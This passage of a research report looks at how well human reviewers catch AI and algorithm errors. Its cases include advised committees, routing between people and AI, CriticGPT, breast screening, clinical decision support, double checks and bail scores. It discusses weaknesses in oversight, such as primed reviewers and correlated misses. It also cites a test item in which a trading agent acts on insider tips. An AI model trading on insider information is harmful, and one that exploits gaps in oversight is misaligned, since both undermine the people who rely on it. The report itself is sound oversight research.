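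One group worked without help. A second group saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group used Gemini 3 Flash, which split each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. These averages are similar because committees with help did worse on items the model got wrong and better on items it got right. On items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with Gemini's questions. On items that the models got right, committee accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher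 with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points higher with Gemini's.

The table puts these results in the terms used earlier, treating the committee's answer as the final decision. Several entries are calculated from the published figures. People without help never saw the AI's answer, so their catch rate is the share of the AI's mistakes that their own answers would have corrected.

| | Sonnet's answers, no help | Sonnet's answers, help from Sonnet | Gemini's answers, no help | Gemini's answers, help from Gemini |
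|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 35% | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Catch rate | 37% | 21% | 36% | 22% |
| False override rate | 24% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| Residual error rate | 37.5% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 35.5% |
| Break-even AI error rate | 39% | 44% | 38% | 33% |

Gemini's help reduced total errors because committees overrode half as many of its correct answers. However, committees with help also corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes. That could be a good trade if all errors matter equally, but it is a bad one if the person is there to stop the AI's mistakes. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, committees were 89.7% accurate without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's questions.

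These comparisons were not randomised. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned to them. People with assistants may have been less skilled or less careful, but that wouldn't easily explain why they did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from a wrong suggestion. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a deception item was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. Gemini's approach often left people little to work out themselves. On cultural knowledge questions, it filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions in advance.

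In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The correct answer was "not deceptive", which all three people without help chose. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the report deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unaided group. They seem to have followed the AI despite having doubts.

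### Who should decide each case?

Routing tries to use people's answers only where they are better than the AI's. Shi and colleagues found plenty of room for this. Committees without help were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%, so a router that always picked the right side would have reached

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Sending every item to the committee would have gained the same 12.7 points but lost 15.5, leaving accuracy at 62.5%. To be useful, a router has to send the committee more items where it raises accuracy than items where it lowers it.

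The researchers tested rules that chose whichever side was more confident, switched to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, or predicted from both sides' confidence who would be right. They tried these rules on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI.

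That is a demanding baseline, because it requires knowing in advance whether the committee or Sonnet is better at each task. One simple rule did perform slightly better than Sonnet alone. It used the committee's answer only when the three people agreed with one another more than Sonnet's five attempts did. On the held-out test items, this raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, while a perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

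### What a router needs from a confidence score

Suppose an AI is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches the AI's accuracy, but it is useless for routing because every case gets the same score. Routing requires scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, it was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for the level of agreement within the human committee. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but did not necessarily improve this separation.

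Even a score that does this well may not show where people would do better, because some cases are hard for everyone. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five attempts were split, the committee alone was right 33 times and Sonnet alone 17 times. On reasoning puzzles where the attempts were split, the committee alone was right only 11 times and Sonnet alone 17 times.

Confident mistakes are a worse problem, since a router that relies on confidence won't send them to a person. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that the committee got right. The simple rule kept Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39.

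Researchers found similar problems in other experiments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that routing cases between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for their experiment to distinguish from zero. On deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied quiz teams of people and AI agents. A router's choice matters only when the people and the AI disagree, and in those cases the agents' reported confidence was close to chance at predicting whether the agents were right.

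### Where routing worked

Routing did better in an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the people who judged each sentence.

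The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and people were right on 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest cut the error rate from 12.3% to 10.7%, a risk-reduction factor of 1.15. People handled only about 15% of the cases.

The researchers chose the threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Successful routing requires the AI's accuracy to fall sharply as its confidence drops and people's accuracy to fall less, as happened in this experiment.

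*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), another fact-checking experiment, also found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the AI's prediction had negligible benefit. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason not to ask them to review every case. This approach may also suit medical screening. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites work by Dvijotham and colleagues in which routing cases between an AI and clinicians improved diagnostic accuracy and reduced workload.

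### An assistant that cites the documents

The most encouraging result for assistants comes from a simulation of court work. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can issue a default judgment in the plaintiff's favour. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that needed correction before judgment.

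The team built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to find relevant quotations and tables in the case file. Software checks that each passage appears in the file. The model then gives a recommendation on whether the case meets a requirement and links its explanation to the passages, so a reviewer can open the original page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without this assistant. After training, each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26% less time per requirement. They made 47% fewer errors about the date of the last payment, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 62% fewer about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

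Most of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. On those three requirements, the published rates imply that students without the assistant made 105 errors in 612 decisions. They missed 12 defects and raised 93 false alarms, in which they judged a requirement unmet although the case had met it. Students with the assistant missed 10 defects and raised 41 false alarms. The assistant probably helped them find evidence they would otherwise have overlooked in a file of about 55 pages.

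The pattern was reversed for a fourth requirement, that the amount requested in the judgment must not exceed the amount in the original complaint. Students missed one of 18 violations with the assistant and seven without it, but they also made more false alarms with it, so total errors hardly changed.

The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. The average error rate was about 11.6% for unaided students, 7.3% for the assistant alone and 6.3% for students using it. The assistant therefore cut students' errors by nearly half, but the students, as a safeguard, reduced the assistant's error rate by a factor of only about 1.2. Worledge and colleagues did not show that the difference between the assistant alone and students using it was statistically significant.

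### Why did this assistant do better?

Checkable evidence may be part of the answer. A student can open the cited page and see whether it gives the date of the last payment, but someone judging whether a message is deceptive has no such source to check, and the assistant may only be able to offer a persuasive reason. We can't tell from the court experiment how much the citations contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them.

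Jain and colleagues tested this more directly on the sentences their AI was unsure about. Where the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

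Accuracy reached 91.3% with both routing and evidence, 1.4 times that of the AI alone. Some of the gain over routing alone may have come from practice, since the people who worked with the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with more experienced participants, evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

The assistant's accuracy also matters. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, so students usually gained by following it. The models in Shi and colleagues' experiment were right on only about 65% of items. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it helped people. Committees were 26.3 percentage points less accurate on those questions with Sonnet's suggestions than without them.

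Perhaps the most important difference is whose errors people were looking for. In the court experiment, debt buyers had made the errors in the filings, and there was no particular reason to expect the assistant to miss them. Shi and colleagues measured how well people corrected a model while the same model was advising them, so its advice was likely to be wrong on the items where they needed to disagree with it.

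A different model might be a better adviser, but it may share many of the same weaknesses. In their data, Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.60) than either model's did with people's (0.41). People may also give too much weight to agreement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists wrongly treated an AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, and that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

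### AI critics

An AI can sometimes find another model's mistakes even when the two share an origin. OpenAI built CriticGPT from the same underlying model as ChatGPT and trained it to criticise code that ChatGPT wrote (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Most of the training used code in which contractors had planted bugs. CriticGPT then found more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

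Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, because they often deleted its comments. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Contractors who saw its criticism agreed that there was a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without criticism, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of this gap may be due to routing, because the contractors saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

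AI critics have since become much stronger. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors researchers had planted in scientific papers, and several models together found 83.3%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

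These newer results measure the critics' own work, not the decisions of people who use them. A longer list of criticisms may help someone find more real errors, but they still have to work out which criticisms are wrong.

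## How much does a second, independent check add?

A second check usually removes fewer errors than its catch rate suggests, because two checkers tend to miss the same errors. In Kenya, an AI that checked clinicians' decisions reduced diagnosis and treatment errors by 13% to 16%, but a later trial found no clear benefit to patients. In Swedish breast screening, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers with far fewer readings. There is little good evidence that having two nurses check each dose of medicine reduces errors, although children's hospitals have done it for decades.

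### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose one check misses a share m1 of errors and another misses a share m2. If the misses are independent, the second check does just as well on the errors that got past the first as on all the others, and the share that both miss is m1 × m2. If the misses are correlated with coefficient φ, the share that both miss is

m1m2 + φ√(m1(1 − m1)m2(1 − m2))

Here φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two checks' results, with a miss scored 1 and a catch scored 0. It is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the two checks tend to miss the same errors.

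Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the independent version to defend AI as a second layer of safety in laboratories. The paper responds to Zhou and colleagues, who built a test of laboratory safety and concluded that current models were unsafe to use because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that an AI doesn't need to be that accurate to be useful alongside a person. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, the share that both miss is

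0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

Adding the AI would then reduce missed hazards from 20% to 6%, a factor of 3.3. But at φ = 0.41, the correlation that Shi and colleagues measured between people's errors and a model's, the share is

0.06 + 0.41 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 13.5%

Adding the AI now reduces missed hazards by a factor of only 1.5. The AI still spots 70% of all hazards, but only about a third of those the person misses. The table uses the same correlation for all three of Radpour's examples.

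| | Person alone misses | AI alone misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, φ = 0.41 | Factor from adding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, weaker AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 16.0% | 2.5 falls to 1.2 |
| Rested person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 13.5% | 3.3 falls to 1.5 |
| Tired person, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 24.4% | 3.3 falls to 2.0 |

Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, particularly when people defer to the AI. When the AI only advises, Radpour argues, errors remain largely uncorrelated because a model doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers. This is a good reason to expect an AI to catch some human lapses of attention, but the paper doesn't measure the correlation.

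Two checks can also miss the same hazards because they are hard to spot. Suppose three quarters of hazards are easy, and the person misses 5% of them and the AI 10%. The rest are hard, and the person misses 65% and the AI 90%. Overall, the person misses 20% and the AI 30%. Even if neither influences the other, they both miss the same 15% of hazards, rather than the 6% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

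The 6% figure also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If they act on half, 13% of hazards are missed when the misses are independent, and almost 17% when φ = 0.41.

A second check can also add false alarms, which Radpour treats as a minor drawback. The earlier example had a reviewer who catches half of an AI's mistakes and spoils 2% of its correct answers. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, that reviewer leaves 6.8% of final decisions wrong. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently and either one can overturn the AI, missed errors fall from 5% of all cases to 2.5%, but spoiled answers rise from 1.8% to 3.6%. The final error rate is 6.1%, so the second reviewer removes only about a tenth of the errors left by the first.

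### AI as a second reader of mammograms

Breast screening is a good place to study second checks because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes three ways to add an AI. It can replace one of the readers, decide which scans need a second reader, or mark suspicious areas for the radiologists.

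The largest randomised trial, Sweden's MASAI, combined the last two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist.

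Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 82 with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial makes an increase of 20% or more unlikely but doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

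Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that a later screening round would have found, or that might never have caused symptoms, so the higher sensitivity does not mean that AI support reduced missed cancers by a quarter. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm.

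MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can replace many second readings with AI support. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of an independent second check. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and two radiologists each read the scans without seeing the others' results. Hall (2023) reports that, among 55,581 women, one radiologist and the AI detected cancer about as well as two radiologists, or better. The AI was a reasonable substitute for the second radiologist, but two radiologists may also miss many of the same cancers.

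A study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, gives a better idea of how much the misses overlap. It covers 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist 43.7%. But the AI found only 25.0% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed at screening. If the misses were independent, it should have found about 54% of these too. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see on the original scan, or not yet there, and no second reader could have found those.

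When an AI finds a cancer that a radiologist missed, the finding helps only if the person making the final decision accepts it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used scans from 50,000 women at two NHS centres to simulate replacing the second radiologist with an AI. When the two readings disagreed, other radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. After that, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. The deciding radiologists rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected its warnings about some women who later turned out to have cancer.

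### An AI that checks clinicians' decisions

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that checked clinicians' decisions for errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. The clinician could then change the decision or leave it.

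Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in the background and recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

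| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 1.47 |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 1.11 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 1.19 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 1.15 |

The factors are small partly because the AI missed many errors. The doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the AI's final rating of the treatment was green.

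Clinicians also ignored many of the AI's warnings at first. Initially, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The results in the table come from this later period, so they reflect both the AI and the campaign to get clinicians to use it.

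The doctors judged written notes, so clinicians may have scored better partly because the AI prompted them to record more. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. If those disagreements were random, they would tend to hide a real improvement rather than create a false one. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

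A later trial in the same network tested whether AI Consult helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

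After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw difference favoured care without the tool, perhaps because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients with the tool and 585 without. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

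Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. In this study, the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice.

The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians who had it had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. This fits the earlier study, but it doesn't guarantee that patients will do better. The doctors in that study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors evidently don't cause a failure within two weeks, so preventing some of them may have little visible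 effect.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The review found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one.

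*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a risk-reduction factor of 1.4, but less than one error prevented per 1,000 medicines. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

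In the review by Koyama and colleagues, only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) made that distinction in a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how a dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's records to identify errors.

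Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these and an independent check on 1% (36 doses). The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with their potential severity.

Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the policy didn't require it. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may pay more attention when they think a check is worthwhile, but nurses who volunteer to check may also be more careful to begin with.

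Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks brought no benefit over single checks. However, the interval around their estimate includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error, so a modest benefit is possible. The comparison wasn't randomised, and doses that missed a required check may differ from the rest in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work.

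The time that double-checking takes is clearer. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If checks took as long in the older comparison, preventing one error would have required about 124 hours of checking.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agrees that good studies are lacking but supports independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. This is reasonable, because most of the evidence against double-checking comes from primed checks, in which the first checker shares information that could influence the second. But if a policy produces an independent check for only one dose in a hundred, the benefit of independent checking should be counted for that dose alone.

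### What makes a check independent

In an independent check, a nurse reads the prescription, calculates the dose and writes it down before hearing a colleague's figure. If the colleague instead holds up a syringe and asks the nurse to confirm the dose, the check is primed. The nurse then starts from an answer that is probably right, and may look for confirmation instead of calculating the dose. Each nurse may also rely on the other to be careful.

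A simple model illustrates the cost. Suppose the first person misses 20% of errors, and the second would miss 30% if working alone. If the second person accepts the first one's answer without really checking in half of cases, the share that both miss is

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 13%

That is more than twice the 6% they would miss if the second person always worked independently. The same loss occurs if a second reviewer of an AI's output can see that a colleague has already approved it.

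Rules alone may not make people work independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's wards, found that the second check was largely done for show, to meet a two-signature requirement. Nurses lacked the time and staff to do it properly, and some saw little point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been right for days. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists similar barriers, including interruptions and crowded workplaces. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that anyone checked independently.

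Checks are easier to keep independent when the procedure controls what people can see. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without access to the AI's result. They saw that result only in a later meeting about scans that a radiologist or the AI had flagged.

Most human review of AI is a primed check, because the reviewer sees the AI's answer first. A second reviewer who sees the same answer is primed too. The EU requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, which may stop them from influencing each other, but both still start from the software's proposed match.

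Hiding the AI's answer from a reviewer prevents it from influencing them, but the case is still just as hard to judge. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people who judged the photographs before seeing any advice still made many of the same mistakes as the AI. A second check is more likely to catch these errors if it uses different evidence, such as another document or a new measurement, than if another person looks at the same picture.

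An organisation can use seeded errors to measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap, provided each reviewer records an answer before they confer. If each misses 30 of 100 seeded errors and their misses are independent, they should have about nine misses in common. If they have 20 in common, the second reviewer has caught only ten of the 30 errors the first one missed.

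## What happens in courts, public services and other workplaces?

People who can override an algorithm at work sometimes improve on it and sometimes do worse. A Wisconsin judge imposed unnecessary bail less often than a risk score alone would have. In Colorado, children seem to have suffered less harm when child-protection workers had a risk score they were free to ignore. But managers who often overrode a hiring test chose people who left their jobs sooner.

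These studies cover real decisions, but they can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows the right answer to every case.

### Why errors are harder to count at work

If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the error is visible, but if the judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can see the mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers observe. A company likewise never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked. In child protection, an investigation may prevent the harm that an algorithm predicted, which makes a good prediction look like a false alarm.

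The law may also require more than accurate predictions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that some US states tell judges to weigh both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new crime. The New York statute they cite covers only the risk of missing court. Releasing someone who will return to court but may shoplift in the meantime could therefore be a mistake in one state but not in another.

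Even "release" is ambiguous. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of pretrial decisions in Utah, points out that a defendant whom the judge orders released may stay in jail because of an earlier charge or an immigration case.

### Bail in Wisconsin

Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The score tested, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the ratings and the recommendation if the case number was even, and neither if it was odd.

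The score made almost no difference in the 1,891 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. Defendants in the two groups were about equally likely to miss court or commit a new crime.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for comparing errors in this trial even though some outcomes are missing. The table illustrates the method with the counts from the original paper.

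| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then committed a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail required, so behaviour without bail is unknown | 252 | 256 |

Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. With the score, the judge released seven more of these people, and so must have required bail unnecessarily from seven fewer. The judge also released 11 fewer people who went on to commit a crime. Together, these changes avoided fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 cases. The same calculation for missed court dates gives about eight more errors with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's accuracy for any outcome.

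Testing whether the judge works as a safeguard requires a different comparison, between the judge's decisions and those of the algorithm alone. The algorithm never set bail by itself, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on its error rate. When the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, they could see whether that person stayed out of trouble. But when the judge required bail and the algorithm recommended release, they couldn't see what the person would have done if released.

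These limits were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. It would also have made more errors overall than the judge if the aim was to predict violent crime.

Whether the judge's decisions were better overall than the algorithm's depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those values, the data didn't clearly favour either.

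So this judge was probably a useful safeguard against a harsh algorithm, but seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it.

The trial covers a single judge, and the analysis uses interim data from about 40% of its cases. The algorithm is a simple points system. The researchers also tested the language model Llama 3, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, but that model dates from 2024 and was given only the information the points system used. The judge also had the police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

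### Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia, judges used risk scores to help decide sentences for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed judges' sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or lower the rate of imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways.

The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that people with higher risk scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

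Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, partly because young people may be less to blame for what they do. Leniency towards a high-risk 19-year-old is an error if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime. The judges may have understood the score but disagreed with its aim. A researcher who counted every departure from the score as a false override would be deciding a moral question without saying so.

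In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research from several fields and concluded that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. If a tool barely changes judges' decisions, it is unlikely to reduce crime or imprisonment, however accurate it is.

### Child protection

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) is a rare study of how staff handle an algorithm's real mistakes. The staff answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect and used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. A software fault caused the system to miscalculate some information about families' past contact with child services, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score.

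The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, probably in part because they could still see the correct history in the county's records. The physicians in the invented-disease experiment described earlier had only the AI's label to go on, and most failed to see that it was meaningless.

This is good evidence that workers can tell some wrong scores from right ones under real conditions. It doesn't show how many errors they removed, because a worker can ignore a wrong score and still make the wrong decision. In a later paper on the same fault, Chouldechova (2022) found that decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the agency introduced the tool. So the workers were using the score, but still departed from it more often when it was wrong.

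Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tracked what happened to 4,681 children in a randomised trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

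The researchers linked the children to hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose workers had the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The 95% interval for that change runs from roughly a 43% decrease to a 2% increase.

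The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but borderline. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. All six moved in the right direction, though, and the score made no difference when a technical problem kept workers from seeing it.

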